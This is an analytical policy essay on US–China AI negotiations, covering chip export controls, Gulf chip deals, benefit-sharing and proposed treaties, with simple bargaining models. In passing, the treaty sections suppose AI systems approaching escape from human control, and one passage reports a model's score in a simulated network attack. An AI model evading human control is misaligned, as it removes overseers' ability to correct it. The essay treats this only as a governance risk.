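*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024), written by a lawyer who had worked at OpenAI, proposed a common set of conditions in place of separate deals. A member state would hold frontier models on its territory to shared safety standards and monitor its largest computing providers. It would also help keep high-risk AI, and the chips and cloud services needed to build it, away from states outside the agreement. In return, it would keep its own access to that hardware and receive a share of AI's benefits. These could include subsidised use of frontier models, computing capacity to run them, help adapting them to local needs, or cash. The states that gain most from AI would pay for these benefits. A member that broke the rules would risk being expelled and losing access to frontier hardware and software.

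Most countries would find this promise easy to keep, since they have no frontier developers to regulate. The United States would have the most to regulate and would probably pay the most. It would also be the hardest member to punish, because the others would lose their main source of chip designs and models if they expelled it. O'Keefe suggests inspections, peer reviews among members, and procedures to check the "unilateral impulses" of powerful states. These measures might expose an American breach, but it is hard to see how they would stop one.

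Michel Justen takes up the benefits side of this plan in *Sharing the AI Windfall*. He treats benefit-sharing as a trade, and suggests different terms for different partners:

| Partner | What the United States gives | What it gets |
|---|---|---|
| Allies | Monitored access to its best unreleased models | Domestic measures to stop weaponised AI from spreading |
| States in the chip supply chain, such as Taiwan | More military protection and money | Secure supplies and tighter controls on competitors |
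| Competitors | Specialised AI that helps defence more than attack | A halt to certain high-risk development, and no theft of American models |

Justen doubts that benefits alone would be enough for the last of these. If China stopped its most advanced AI work in exchange for access to American systems, the United States could later withdraw that access. He therefore separates benefit-sharing from power-sharing, in which the recipient gets something that changes the balance of power between the two states, such as a frontier model's weights or a veto over its use. Power-sharing would be more convincing but would require much larger concessions from the supplier. Another problem is that rewarding restraint gives countries a reason to speed up their AI programmes first, so that they have more to give up.

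Both proposals also assume that the US government controls the benefits, but most of them now belong to companies. The government would need those companies' agreement or new legal powers before it could promise anyone cheap access to a model.

### The seller's hold after delivery

Once chips reach a foreign data centre, the supplier has much less leverage over the buyer. O'Keefe warns that a badly designed scheme could let a state leave the agreement and keep the chips and model weights it had received. Remote access to a model avoids this because the supplier can end it at any time, but that also makes the access worth less to the buyer.

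Suppose access to a model is worth 10 a year to a country, or 50 over five years. If its government thinks there is a 20 percent chance each year that Washington will cut it off permanently, the expected value falls to about 27, before counting the disruption. The country should then concede about half as much for access as it would if it trusted the supplier completely. Chips in its own data centre that provided the same benefit would be worth nearly the full 50. The country would concede more for the chips, but once it had them, it would have less reason to keep the promises it made to get them.

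Justen likewise says that revocable benefits require more credibility. Buyers had doubts well before the June 2026 order that cut off allied users. In IMD's *From consumers to code* (2025), Simon Evenett and two colleagues argued that a government willing to use access to its consumer market as a weapon in trade disputes might do the same with AI. They advised other countries to build their own systems and bargain together.

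A supplier can sell chips and still keep some leverage by delivering them in instalments, having its own companies run the data centres, or granting permissions that expire. New generations of chips also help, because a buyer that wants to stay near the frontier has to buy again every few years. Washington can use access to future chips to control how buyers use the ones already sold. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule issued in November, requires a licence to export chips to overseas data centres that remotely supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. Governments that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions or a worse export status.

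These methods work only while the buyer expects to need more American chips. Data centres abroad also give the host government leverage, because it could seize them. Winter-Levy cited Egypt's seizure of the Suez Canal in 1956 as a possible precedent if AI becomes valuable enough.

### The Gulf chip agreements

The Gulf monarchies have bargained over nearly all of this. In 2024 Microsoft formed a partnership with G42, an AI company backed by Abu Dhabi. According to Winter-Levy, G42 had reportedly sold its holdings in Chinese firms and removed its Huawei equipment, but Microsoft waited a long time for export licences. So the United States won a large concession while it was still withholding most of the chips. But Emirati sources told Winter-Levy that Chinese officials cited the delay as evidence that Washington was an unreliable partner.

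The deals grew much larger when Trump toured the region in May 2025. The table lists the announced plans and the main permissions that followed.

| Country | Announced plans | Permission | Washington's remaining hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | A 5-gigawatt AI campus; hundreds of thousands of Nvidia chips | Up to 35,000 chips for G42 (November 2025); licence-free access for approved users (July 2026) | G42's approval expires in April 2027 unless Washington acts |
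| Saudi Arabia | 600,000 Nvidia chips for Humain, a state-backed AI company | Up to 35,000 chips (November 2025) | Licences for further chips |
| Qatar | An economic partnership worth at least $1.2 trillion | Up to 300,000 chips through 2028 (November 2026) | American companies will operate two-thirds of the chips |

Permissions have lagged far behind plans. Humain announced its 600,000-chip plan on the same day that Washington authorised 35,000, less than 6 percent of that number (Hancock, *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk*, 2026). Installation is slower still. In October 2026 Humain and Nvidia announced a project of up to 84 megawatts, but large-scale deployment is due to start only in mid-2027. Fifty megawatts of that capacity is for an unnamed American customer (The National, *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan*, 2026).

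The promises to the United States need the same caution. Qatar's promised $1.2 trillion is more than five times its annual output, so it is better seen as an ambition than as a payment. The security conditions are more concrete. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) lists controls on physical and remote access and a requirement that operators check who their customers are. It does not mention safety standards for frontier models, which were the main point of O'Keefe's plan.

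The Emirates have improved their position the most. In July 2026 Washington moved them into a group of countries, mostly close allies, to which exports need fewer licences. *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) reports that they are the only member of the group outside the multilateral export control regimes, and that neither Israel nor Saudi Arabia is in the group. The Commerce Department cited the Emirates' "key role" during the American and Israeli strikes on Iran, as well as their investment in the United States. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) adds that they had committed to protecting sensitive technology. Help in a war has nothing to do with AI, but the United States needed it, and the Emirates got better access to chips after providing it.

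Licence-free access also ended a long series of small negotiations. Each licence for G42 had given American officials a chance to ask for more, or to argue about whether the company might serve Chinese customers. A former Commerce official told Freifeld that there would be no more room for that debate inside the administration. Senator Elizabeth Warren objected that the Emirati royal behind G42 had secretly bought 49 percent of World Liberty Financial, a Trump crypto company. If private business influenced the decision, some of the benefit of American leverage went to the president's company rather than to the country.

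Washington kept some leverage. Steptoe's *Department of Commerce Upgrades the UAE to Favorable Export Control Status* points out that the approvals for G42 and its affiliate Core42 lapse automatically on 6 April 2027 unless the government issues a new notice. That gives American officials a date on which to ask for more. Threatening to let the approvals lapse would be a strong move if they were prepared to do it, but by then American companies will have more of their own computing capacity in Abu Dhabi, and the United States may still want Emirati help against Iran.

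## The case for reaching an agreement while the lead lasts

The United States had more leverage over the Emirates before it eased their access to chips than it has now. Supporters of an early agreement with China make a similar argument about the American lead in AI. They expect the lead to lose value over time, so they want Washington to trade it now for commitments that will outlast it.

### What waiting does to the terms

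In the starting case, the outside options were 40 for the leader and 10 for the follower, and a deal worth 100 was split 65/35. Suppose the two governments can sign now or in two years. If the follower's outside option rises to 30 in the meantime, the later deal is split 55/45, and the leader loses 10 by waiting. If denial lowers that option to 0, the split becomes 70/30, and the leader gains 5. On these numbers, the leader should wait only if it thinks the follower has less than a one in three chance of catching up.

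The delay itself also leaves both sides worse off, because they get only their outside options until they sign. The next table shows the values spread evenly over ten years, assuming no deal for the first two.

| What happens | Follower's later option | Later split | Leader's ten-year total | Follower's ten-year total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They sign now | – | – | 65 | 35 |
| They wait, and the follower catches up | 30 | 55/45 | 52 | 38 |
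| They wait, and denial works | 0 | 70/30 | 64 | 26 |

Over ten years, the leader does slightly worse by waiting, even if denial succeeds. Waiting is better only if the agreement would matter for more than twelve years, or if the wider gap also improves the leader's own outside option. If the value of that option rose from 40 to 60, as in the earlier example of tighter controls, the leader would get 72 by waiting.

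The dispute is mostly about whether the gap will grow or shrink, and the two governments may disagree on that. An American government that trusts denial to work will want at least 64 to sign, and a Chinese government that expects to catch up will want at least 38. Those demands total 102, but there is only 100 to divide, so they will not sign. If both expected China to catch up, they would need only 52 and 38, and splitting the remaining 10 equally would give 57/43. A leader that wants a quick agreement therefore shouldn't expect 65, because the follower will want at least what it could get by waiting.

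### Why the opportunity might pass

People who want an early deal disagree about what is running out. Brundage and Werner (2025) argue in *America First Meets Safety First* that it is the lead itself. They accept that export controls have slowed China, but think it will still get very powerful AI later, because it has plenty of skilled engineers and Washington cannot forever deny it the computing power it lacks. Extra computing power also brings diminishing returns, so the United States can't count on staying ahead by building more.

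Brundage and Werner would negotiate before Beijing fully mobilises its industry. They warn that if China's leaders came to see American AI as a threat to the Communist Party's rule, China could build a data centre of 5 or 10 gigawatts much faster than the United States could. It might also attack the chip supply chain or bring forward an invasion of Taiwan. McGuire expects a frightened China to sign an agreement, but Brundage and Werner fear it would respond in these ways instead, so they want Washington to reassure Beijing while continuing to compete. Their argument is weakest on the data centre, which would need chips as well as electricity, and by their own account China is short of chips.

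Charlie Andrade, an undergraduate at the University of Kansas, also worries that AI will become as hard to govern as trade once Chinese developers have customers across Southeast Asia and the Middle East and anyone can download a powerful open-weight model. In *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026), a runner-up in China Focus' annual essay contest, he counts about two dozen frontier organisations in the United States and China, few enough that governments could summon their chief executives by name. American tariffs and export controls had to reach some 50,000 exporters, and companies rerouted their trade. China's share of direct American imports fell by eight percentage points between 2017 and 2024, while total imports kept rising as buyers moved to Vietnam, Mexico and Taiwan.

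If both governments are losing control of AI, the value of an agreement between them falls. Suppose it falls from 100 to 80 while the outside options stay at 40 for the leader and 10 for the follower. The split goes from 65/35 to 55/25, so each side loses 10 by waiting. The follower gains from delay when the lead is shrinking, but in this case it has as much reason to hurry as the leader.

Events since the essay count partly against it. *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (MacCarthy, 2026) reported in July that Washington was using export controls to decide which American models could go on general release, and that China was moving toward keeping its most capable models closed. Both governments were increasing their control over their developers, though neither can recall a model that people have already downloaded.

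Sebastian Mallaby, a colleague of McGuire's at the Council on Foreign Relations, starts from a third premise, that a lead of a few months already matters less than how quickly each country puts AI to use. His argument therefore doesn't depend on the lead shrinking further. He supported the chip controls in January 2023, but in *The New York Times* in April 2026 he argued that they had failed. The following month he told *The Wire China* that China was only six months behind and that he wasn't sure what the controls were achieving.

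He worries most about criminals and terrorists getting hold of an open-weight model as good at hacking as Anthropic's Mythos. He would base a deal on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which let countries without nuclear weapons have civilian nuclear power if they promised not to build a bomb. Washington and Beijing would review powerful models before release and stop developers from publishing their weights. They would then supply AI to any country that accepted the same rules. He reasons that other countries would have to agree because none of them can build the whole chain from chips to models alone.

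Mallaby bases his hopes for Chinese cooperation on an eight-day book tour and about 30 conversations, in which people kept raising AI safety unprompted. He acknowledges the limits of this evidence, and his Chinese translator warned him that the Party had little wish to do anything but accelerate. The Harvard law professor Jack Goldsmith raised a different objection with him, that inspectors can tell a reactor from a warhead, whereas the same AI model can have civilian and military uses.

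### Offering to lift the chip controls

Mallaby would consider loosening the controls, but only in exchange for a deal. If they do the United States little good and Chinese companies badly want them gone, they are ideal to trade away. Suppose China would gain 15 points from lifting them and the United States would lose 5. Both would be better off if the United States lifted them in return for any Chinese concession that is worth more than 5 points to the United States and sets China back by less than 15.

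It is hard to argue both that the controls barely slow China and that China would concede a lot to have them lifted. Mallaby could reply that the controls have hurt particular companies and that Beijing sees them as an act of aggression. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) agrees with him that chip controls alone won't stop China from developing advanced AI, but doubts that they are the right thing to bargain with. The Carnegie Endowment supports talks but would reject any exchange of chips for safety commitments.

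McGuire thinks the sacrifice is far greater than 5. In a debate with Mallaby on a Council on Foreign Relations podcast, *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates*, he predicted that the controls would constrain China more as frontier models needed more chips. China has more energy, more data and perhaps a talent for deploying technology quickly, so with American chips it might pull ahead, and he doubted that it would then honor the agreement. He called a world in which the two countries managed AI jointly "profoundly more risky" than one with a large American advantage.

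He also asked why the United States should make concessions at all when China has its own reasons to keep dangerous models away from terrorists. During the Cold War, Washington quietly cooperated with Moscow on permissive action links, the coded locks that prevent the use of a stolen nuclear weapon, while competing with it on almost everything else. The Chinese move toward closed models supports McGuire, since Beijing may do part of what Mallaby wants without receiving anything in return. Mallaby's best answer is that China might restrict such models at home but still let its companies release them abroad, and a promise not to do that could be worth a concession.

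### Why the follower might not keep its promise

An early agreement has to outlast the lead that produced it. The 65/35 deal gives the follower 35. If the follower's outside option later rises to 30, it may ask for better terms, but it would be worse off leaving. Once the option exceeds 35, the follower gains by breaking the deal, and at 45 it would gain 10.

The leader can prevent this by penalizing a breach or by adjusting the terms. With a penalty of 20, the deal holds as long as the follower is more likely than not to be caught and punished. Alternatively, raising the follower's share to 46 would keep it in the agreement and leave the leader with 54, still well above the leader's outside option of 40. A leader that insists on never changing its original terms may end up with no agreement.

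The political scientist James Fearon showed in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) how serious this commitment problem can become. In his model, two states know each other's strength and motives perfectly, but one of them is about to become stronger. That state would like to promise not to use its new strength to demand more, but no one can hold it to the promise, so the other state may attack while it still has the advantage. The declining state may do this even if it does not expect an invasion, because it fears the peace terms it would have to accept later.

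Powell (2006) showed in *War as a Commitment Problem* that bargaining fails if power shifts, from one period to the next, by more than the total the two sides would gain from a settlement. In the starting case, the leader gets 40 without a deal, the follower gets 10, and a deal adds 50. Suppose the leader could secure its 40 for good by acting alone, and both sides care about the long run. If the follower's no-deal payoff will rise from 10 to 30, the follower can credibly leave the leader as much as 70 later, so they can still settle. If it will rise to 65, the leader can count on no more than 35 in any future deal and does better to take its 40 now.

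A shrinking lead gives a state reason to seek an early treaty, but it can also give that state reason to attack early, since "acting alone" might mean sabotaging the follower's AI projects. If the leader is about to build superintelligence, the follower is losing ground and can have the same reason to attack. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's theory to this situation and argues that commitment problems contribute to a significant risk of pre-emptive war.

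Powell also covers bargaining over things that are themselves sources of power. His examples are Czechoslovakia in 1938 and the Golan Heights in 1967, and AI chips fit just as well. Chips that China received in return for a safety commitment would improve its outside option and help it demand more next time. Powell finds that states can usually bargain over such things successfully if each concession shifts the balance of power only a little. If a war would destroy a fifth of what is at stake, bargaining collapses only if one side's chance of winning jumps by at least 25 percentage points. This is a reason to deliver chips in small batches, each after China has done something in return.

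As another remedy, Fearon suggests that a rising state can limit the sources of its own future strength, which it may want to do if that would prevent an attack on it. In AI, compute is the easiest source to limit, and two proposed treaties would limit it in very different ways.

### A halt to superintelligence

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written for MIRI, contains the full text of a draft treaty. The United States and China would run it through an executive council that other powerful states could join later. Neither country would have to trust the other or an international agency, because the treaty protects each country's right to check compliance for itself.

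The treaty limits the arithmetic used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). It bans new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leaves smaller ones unrestricted. The ceiling is very low, since DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, used about four times that much arithmetic. The treaty also bars anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site.

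The treaty also restricts research, because better methods would undo the limits on training. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today would take less than 10²² within five years, and developers could train it without telling anyone. The halt could last for decades, until researchers have a long record of solving the problem of keeping AI under control.

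An agreement would require the leader to give up nearly everything it has been competing for. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the agreement "cedes the U.S. technological lead", may leak secrets to inspectors and would hurt industry and financial markets. They think avoiding even a 10 percent chance of human extinction justifies these harms. A unilateral U.S. halt would achieve little, since they estimate that a Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

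The United States would keep part of its lead at first. People could keep using existing models, including American ones trained far above the new ceiling, and China could not legally train models that match them. Beijing might see that as an attempt to freeze its rival's advantage, which is how it saw the 1963 test-ban treaty.

The strongest objection is that nobody could make either of the two main members stay. Scher and colleagues concede that their methods for finding secret violations would not stop an open one. The treaty provides for sanctions and, ultimately, for disrupting a violator's AI projects, but these measures work much better against a small state than against a nuclear power with a seat on the council. Both countries would also keep their chips, so a government that withdrew could quickly resume training. If McGuire is right about the gap in computing power, the United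 States would resume with far more of it, and China might therefore have more to fear from an American breach than the United States would from a Chinese one. If the chips and the factories were destroyed, restarting could take a decade or more, but Scher and colleagues left that out to keep the treaty politically possible.

A treaty that limits only training may also come too late. According to the draft, once AI can do much of the work of improving AI, a treaty has to control how people run models as well as how they train them. Mallaby noted in 2026 that all the leading developers were already using their own models to write much of the code for the next ones.

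### A treaty that takes effect at a danger threshold

In *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty*, from late 2024, the nonprofit Existential Risk Observatory asks the United States, China and others to agree now to halt unsafe training once AI comes too close to escaping human control. Public AI safety institutes would decide when that point had come. A developer could continue training if it convinced a regulator that the risk of losing control was below a threshold such as 0.002 percent a year, which the proposal gives as the accepted limit for nuclear reactors.

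Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, described some of the mechanisms an agreement could use. Auditors would examine models trained with more than a set amount of compute, as well as their developers' security and management. An international network of institutes could pause development if it judged the risks unacceptable. The paper does not specify the compute threshold, and the proposals it reviews would start regulation at anywhere from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousandfold range.

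This seems to require the leader to give up much less, because companies could keep training and would never have to stop if the danger never came. But a version for the United States and China in the South China Morning Post would replace America's chip controls with rules on equal terms, so Washington would give up the controls at the start. American developers would also have to stop first. If they were eight months ahead, they would reach the threshold eight months before Chinese developers and have to wait there while China caught up. The United States would then lose its entire lead when that lead was most valuable.

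That makes the commitment problem worse. The leader would be promising today to hold back later, when its outside option would be strongest and one more training run might make its lead impossible to close. China would have good reason to doubt that promise.

The most damaging objection concerns the threshold for pausing. When a reader complained that the proposal left the crucial details to the institutes, its author agreed that others still had to work out when to pause. Scher and colleagues argue that no one can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous, so a treaty triggered only once the danger appears may come too late. Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge that current tests cannot show that a model is safe. They also cite an argument that a model that fails a test of dangerous abilities is probably harmless, but one that passes isn't necessarily dangerous. The evidence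 would be most open to dispute when a government had to decide whether to give up its lead.

Andrade wants American and Chinese engineers to agree on how to measure dangerous AI abilities through an existing international standards committee, much as aviation technicians agreed on measurements before governments agreed on how to act on them. MacCarthy would start by exchanging information about risks, without expecting any agreement yet, and work toward safety reviews that apply to every model, American or Chinese. The United States would not have to give up much for either step. But if its lead is shrinking, the talks would use up time without yet binding China to anything.

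## How states without the lead see their own leverage

In September 2026 a Chinese spokesperson offered to continue a government dialogue on AI with the United States, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). But Chinese officials object that Washington wants cooperation while it restricts the chips Chinese companies need. Most other countries depend on both powers and would rather not choose between them.

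### China's stated position

The *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, is one of the fullest statements of the Chinese position. It describes AI as an "international public good" and urges governments to "reduce and remove technology barriers". It would make the United Nations the main channel for global rules, and it encourages leading countries to build infrastructure with poorer ones and set up platforms for recognising each other's safety assessments. The plan does not mention export controls, but governments could hardly remove technology barriers while keeping those controls.

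Chinese spokespeople are more direct. The November 2026 American rule on remote access also required licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, because Washington thought buyers there might pass them on to China. China's foreign ministry called this "typical economic coercion" (Xinhua, *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"*, 2026). The commerce ministry promised to retaliate if Washington enforced the rule (Stanciuc, *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs*, 2026). Donald Trump was due in Shenzhen within hours for a summit where he expected to meet Xi Jinping (*China-US tech tensions flare ahead of Trump-Xi talks*, 2026).

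The suspicion that safety talks are a form of containment is easier to see in how Chinese leaders talk about security than in these statements, none of which expresses it directly. *China sends fresh signal on global AI cooperation at WAIC* (Ma and Zhang, 2026) reports that Xi, in a July 2026 speech, said AI must always remain under human control and urged countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI. If Beijing believes that Washington uses security as a pretext for holding back Chinese industry, it will probably see a proposal to limit powerful models as another such pretext. Beijing would find it harder to dismiss a limit that affected American developers first.

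China also objects to American coalitions. When a reporter asked about a new American agreement with nine countries on AI supply chains, a foreign ministry spokesperson replied that AI was the common wealth of humanity and that no one should form closed, exclusive circles (Zeng, 2026, *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通*).

China's alternative is the World AI Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement in July 2026, including Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Brazil and Ethiopia, according to Caixin Global (2026). By November it had 38 founding members, though China was the first to approve the agreement, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026). A Chinese official quoted in Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China* said any willing government could join. Amodei's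 proposed coalition, by contrast, would admit only countries that met its standards.

The organisation's open membership helps China claim to speak for more of the world, but it doesn't give members the chips they lack. The organisation is also outside the UN system, even though China called a year earlier for the UN to take the lead. China objects to technology barriers, yet it has restricted its own exports of rare earths.

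### Open-weight models as a lever

China has more to offer other countries in models than in chips. In *Two Loops*, a paper for the commission that advises the US Congress on economic and security relations with China, Luong (2026) explains why Beijing supports open-weight models. As a latecomer short of computing power, China wanted as many people as possible to use AI while relying as little as possible on foreign technology. Luong leaves open whether this was a real preference or a way of making the best of the chip controls.

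Developers have adopted China's open models quickly. Chinese models overtook American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, in August 2025. By the end of that year developers had built more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models, more than for any Western family of models. Chinese models are also cheap. In January 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 cost $1.20 per million tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write), while OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which had the same score on a composite index of ability, cost $4.81.

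A cheap substitute reduces the concessions the United States can get in exchange for access to its AI models. If an American model is worth 10 units a year to a country and a free Chinese model is worth 7, the country should concede no more than 3 units a year for access to the American one. China receives nothing directly from that country, but the United States loses most of its leverage there.

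Competition from free models can also help China in its own talks with Washington, because part of America's outside option is what it can earn from everyone else. If that competition cuts America's outside option from 40 to 30 in the starting case, America's share falls from 65 to 60 and China's rises from 35 to 40.

Luong sees a further advantage in factories. A small model adapted to a single task, such as spotting defects on a production line, doesn't need the most advanced chips, and using it produces data that can improve the next version. American export controls mostly target the training of large models, so they do little to stop this. It is less clear how much the data will help. A co-founder of the Chinese developer Z.ai complained in 2025 that the country's high-quality data were "fragmented and scattered".

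Open-weight release is a weak threat because China can withhold only models it has not yet released. Adoption also does not tie users down as a cloud contract does, because a developer who downloaded one free model can download another. Open-weight release weakens American leverage much more than it strengthens China's.

Moonshot's Kimi K3 is also an imperfect substitute for the leading American models. Woodward and Rogoyski report that when British and American government institutes tested it in July 2026, it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network. The leading American models averaged 28.5. Moonshot recommends running K3 on at least 64 accelerators, so a country that wants to replace American models with it may still need American chips.

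### Countries between the two powers

Some countries have enough technology to matter to both the United States and China but can't impose rules on either. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran, 2026) calls them technological swing states. Tran argues that even developers can't fully explain how their AI models behave, and that Washington and Beijing can't reliably verify each other's capabilities or promises. Trust therefore has to come from institutions that audit and certify, which a capable third country can provide. Tran describes three ways these countries turn their position into influence and illustrates each with one country.

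South Korea delays and hedges. It is an American ally and makes more than 60 percent of the world's memory chips, but more than half of its chip exports went to China in 2024. Choosing a side would be expensive and hard to reverse. Suppose the right choice is worth 60 to South Korea, the wrong one is worth 20, and it has an even chance of choosing correctly now. Choosing now is worth 40 on average. If waiting reveals the right choice but reduces its value by 10, waiting is worth 50. Waiting becomes worse than choosing now once the United States and China make that reduction greater than 20.

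After the United States restricted chipmaking equipment in 2022, South Korea won waivers that let Samsung and SK Hynix keep supplying American equipment to their plants in China. Tran sees the waivers as a way of buying time, but in mid-2025 the Trump administration signalled that it might revoke them. Tran also says South Korea gained some protection from its place in the top tier of Biden's chip-export rule, but no administration enforced that rule.

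A government has less leverage than its companies' market share suggests when another government also has legal power over those companies. The South Korean-owned chip plants in China, for example, depend on American equipment. Any of the three governments could disrupt the plants, so Seoul can't promise Beijing that they will keep running. South Korea could threaten to withhold memory chips from American buyers, but Washington could respond by revoking the waivers that let the plants receive American equipment, and South Korea relies on the United States for defence. The Netherlands and Japan face similar American pressure over their chipmaking equipment.

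Singapore practises what Tran calls selective alignment, working with the United States, China and the European Union on separate issues without joining any of them in a wider bloc. Its strengths are undersea cables, data centres and rules for auditing AI, so it can change partners more easily than a country with expensive chip plants. Industry groups have used its 2019 framework for governing AI as a template. Tran argues that companies and neighbouring countries rely on Singapore's certifications because they can't inspect the models themselves.

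The November 2026 licensing rule is a hard test of the strategy of hedging between the United States and China. Washington listed Singapore as a high risk for diverting chips despite its reputation for careful regulation. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also run many of Singapore's data centres, which gives the United States some legal power over them. The rule is meant to keep chips from reaching China, not to stop diplomatic hedging, and companies can still apply for licences. But it shows how quickly one power can make it harder for a state to trade with both.

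A state can hedge between the United States and China only while both think that forcing it to choose would do them more harm than good. South Korea's memory chips give Washington a reason to be patient. A country that mainly buys chips and hosts data centres has less protection. The United Arab Emirates, for example, accepted limits on its cooperation with China in return for American technology.

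India uses normative intermediation, which means changing how other governments describe the problem. When it chaired the G20 group of large economies in 2023, it shifted discussion from security and precaution toward development and inclusion. Tran reports that negotiators adopted this language in later talks on AI. India's membership in American-led technology partnerships and its influence among developing countries both help.

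This is the hardest kind of leverage to measure, because a great power can accept a phrase about inclusion without supplying chips or changing its models. China also now makes much the same appeal to developing countries. Tran doesn't claim that a central position automatically produces leverage, or that all three governments followed deliberate strategies. The cases show these countries gaining more freedom to act, but none shows the United States and China relying on a third country to verify each other's AI.

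### Recognising different rules

Countries could also cooperate without first agreeing on identical rules. *Beyond the AI arms race* (Turbov, 2026) describes a University of Cambridge project that examined 1,041 policy documents from international bodies. The project found that the bodies disagreed about methods but had similar aims, such as protecting data and holding people accountable for what algorithms do. Turbov proposes that governments accept one another's rules when the rules have equivalent effects, which he calls functional equivalence.

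Turbov's main example is transparency. The Asia-Pacific forum APEC emphasises human officials who approve the use of AI in decisions. In Southeast Asia, ASEAN wants people to know when AI has affected a decision about them. The African Union wants explanations that make sense in the local context, and the G20 relies on shared principles. He argues that all four approaches let people examine, contest and correct a decision.

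A government that accepted this approach could sell AI services abroad without copying American, Chinese or European law. It would also have less reason to join one power's bloc just to get its products approved. Turbov adds that countries and organisations gain influence over later rules by hosting negotiations. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, published non-binding AI principles in 2019, and by 2024 the G20 had endorsed them as a baseline.

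Functional equivalence requires someone to decide which rules are equivalent. Telling a loan applicant that AI rejected the application doesn't give the applicant a right to appeal, so the four approaches may differ in effect as well as in form. Because no test can show that a frontier model is safe, the United States and China could each declare its own tests sufficient and reject the other's. What governments say they want in policy documents may also differ from what they enforce. Functional equivalence looks most useful for ordinary trade in AI and least useful for the dangers that a US-China treaty would cover.

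### A say in joint projects

Allies might get more by contributing to the leader's AI than by regulating it. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes that the United States, its allies and private companies build frontier models together. The Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan would contribute their parts of the chip supply chain, Britain and Canada would contribute researchers, and Canada, France and Scandinavia could supply cheap electricity. Belfield argues that America's need for these resources gives allies leverage to demand a place in the project. If Washington shut them out, they could build their own models, or at least slow the American project relative to China's.

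He doubts that the threat is very strong. East Asian allies rely on American protection against China, and he thinks they probably could not replace it themselves and that Britain or France probably would not replace it for them. Money gives allies little extra leverage. Belfield cites a European proposal to spend €100 billion on AI research over five to seven years, while Luong reports that four American companies invested at least $350 billion in 2025 alone. Those companies can also buy most of what they need from allied suppliers without offering allied governments a vote. To get one, the governments would have to be willing to interrupt that trade.

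Even if allies join the project, Belfield expects Washington to make the main decisions after notifying or consulting them. They could object or leave, but he would put the computing clusters in the United States under American security, so a partner that left could withhold only what it had not yet delivered. Allies should therefore settle their rights before they contribute. Britain and Canada gave research and scientists to the American atomic bomb project, but Washington denied them access to the bomb after the war.

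In *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, Liu (2026) wants middle powers to combine their strengths in small groups. She argues that trying to make everything at home can break useful supply chains. Her example of shared production is optical parts for AI chips, where French, Israeli, American and Swedish companies each specialise in a different stage. If every partner needs the others, none can easily coerce the rest.

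Whether partners get better terms by bargaining together depends on what they sell. Suppose two countries can each supply electricity for a data centre, the United States needs only one of them, and the deal adds 20 units of value. If the two countries compete, they will undercut each other until the United States keeps nearly all of that value. If they bargain together, they can expect about 10 units between them.

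Countries with separate chokepoints may do better by negotiating separately when the United States needs both of them, as it might need Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories. If a project produces a gain of 90 and three equally skilled parties split it, each gets 30, so the two allies get 60 between them. If the allies bargain as one party, they get only 45. They would still gain from a promise to support each other if Washington punished one of them.

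That promise would be hard to believe, because middle powers can use trade against each other. In 2019 Japan restricted exports of chipmaking chemicals to South Korea, which responded by developing its own suppliers. Liu uses this case to show how trade can become a weapon.

### What a dependent state can afford

Woodward and Rogoyski assume that most countries will never train frontier models. A cluster of 100,000 chips costs $3 billion to $5 billion, and training one of the leading models of late 2027 may cost another $1 billion to $3 billion. They propose several layers of protection that would let a country keep working if it lost access to foreign models. The table gives rough costs for these layers.

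| What a country pays for | Purpose | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic data centres to run open-weight or licensed models | Keeps government and essential services working after a cut-off | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars |
| Control over data and the legal power to audit AI | Limits foreign access to sensitive information | Modest, mostly legal and administrative |
| Open-weight models adapted to local languages and needs | Fills gaps that large developers neglect | Under $10 million per model |
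| Independent testing and trained staff | Lets the country judge and operate the models it gets | Tens of millions of dollars a year |

Proposals for states without the lead include basic cybersecurity, shared regional computing and agreements that guarantee access to frontier models. Governments should ask producers for published rules on restrictions, advance notice and exemptions for allies. The June 2026 cut-off showed why they might want these in writing. But a guarantee has the same commitment problem as any other promise of supply, and a country with a working fallback will lose less if the producer breaks its promise.

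Britain's public AI computing capacity grew about tenfold within a year of a plan published in January 2025, and the country has a strong institute for testing models. But its main AI supercomputer uses about 5 megawatts, while a single frontier training cluster uses about 25 to 35 times as much. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that Britain's remaining weakness is mostly diplomatic, because it can't buy guaranteed access to American models on its own.

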